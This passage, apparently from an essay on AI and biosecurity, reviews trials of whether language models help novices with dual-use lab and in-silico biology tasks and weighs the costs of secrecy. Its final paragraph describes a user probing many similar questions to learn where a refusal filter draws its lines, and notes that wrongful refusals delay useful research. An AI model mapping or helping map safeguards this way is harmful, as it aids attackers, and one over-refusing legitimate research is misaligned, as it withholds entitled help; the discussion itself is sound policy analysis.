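The participants had more trouble with a DNA assembly task, part of which could be done on paper. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". This is the problem Ouagrham-Gormley describes, but more accurate models could reduce it.

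Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined this task for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage was perhaps 41 percent rather than 21 percent.

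Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical stage anyway, so 41 percent may be too high. They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. That makes a larger effect more likely, but only a new trial with people can show whether there is one. The models in the 2025 trial are well behind those now available. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 almost a year after the trial began, and the strictest filters apply to models of that generation.

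Tests on computers already show larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. This is about a 3.4-fold rise; the published headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On one test, which asked for long answers about virology, novices with models did no better than those without. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) also concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

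High test scores don't necessarily mean that a model would be useful in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) notes that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations, which tests built from published charts may miss. It introduced a set of 100 routine tasks to test how well models interpret such evidence. These tasks still don't measure how well a novice would perform using the model.

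Other trials with people have been small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory studies, with 8 and 10 participants, and neither could establish much. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer trial, which compared how much the company's Beam model and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The participants only wrote plans, the study covered a single pathogen, and the results were not statistically significant. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

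Comparing a new model with an existing one is a sensible way to measure what its release would add. But if each developer compares its model only with the last one released, every step could look small while the total help available to novices grows a great deal. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field applies here. Comparing models with the internet alone, as in the 2025 trial, would show the total help.

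### What secrecy costs

Withholding information can also do harm by delaying a defence. Lewis and colleagues illustrate this with the botulinum toxin that Barash and Arnon reported in 2013. Its sequence was to stay secret until an antitoxin existed, but secrecy reduced the number of research groups that could work on one, which made that condition harder to meet. If the toxin had really been new, patients might have waited longer for a treatment.

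Secrecy also made the claim about the toxin harder to check. The 2025 laboratory trial was easier to check. An advisory board that included experts in biosecurity and virology assessed the risks of publication and approved it, and Rodriguez and colleagues could later examine the participants' records. Without that access, readers might still think that nearly all the failures at the DNA task came from poor manual skill. Paul Keim, who had chaired the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, wrote in a commentary on the toxin that it is unethical to impede competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial motives. AI companies that withhold test results may have similar motives.

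The case for secrecy depends on how bad the worst plausible outcome is. Lewis and colleagues thought the toxin might become a new weapon of terror but was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe, because even state programmes had struggled to spread toxins effectively. They therefore leaned towards at least limited disclosure. They were more cautious about the mousepox result, since a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus could threaten civilisation. Bird flu was a harder case because the natural virus was also a threat, and secrecy that hindered an attacker might also weaken defences against it.

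Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it, as the attempt to ban the book *Spycatcher* did. Lewis and colleagues add that a late attempt to suppress a scientific result tells attackers which approaches experts fear most. Officials can send a similar signal by discussing a threat in general terms. According to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme, and Japan had earlier concluded from the Geneva Protocol's ban on biological weapons that Western powers thought such weapons were useful. If they are right about al-Qaeda, the warnings did more to start its programme than any scientific paper.

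An AI refusal attracts less attention than a public dispute over a paper, because usually only the user sees it. But a user who asks many similar questions can learn which ones are refused. If the filter blocks nearly all of biology, the refusals reveal little about which topics the company considers dangerous, but a more precise filter reveals more. Developers have good reason to make their filters more precise, since wrongful refusals delay useful research, but doing so may also give a patient attacker a better idea of where to look.
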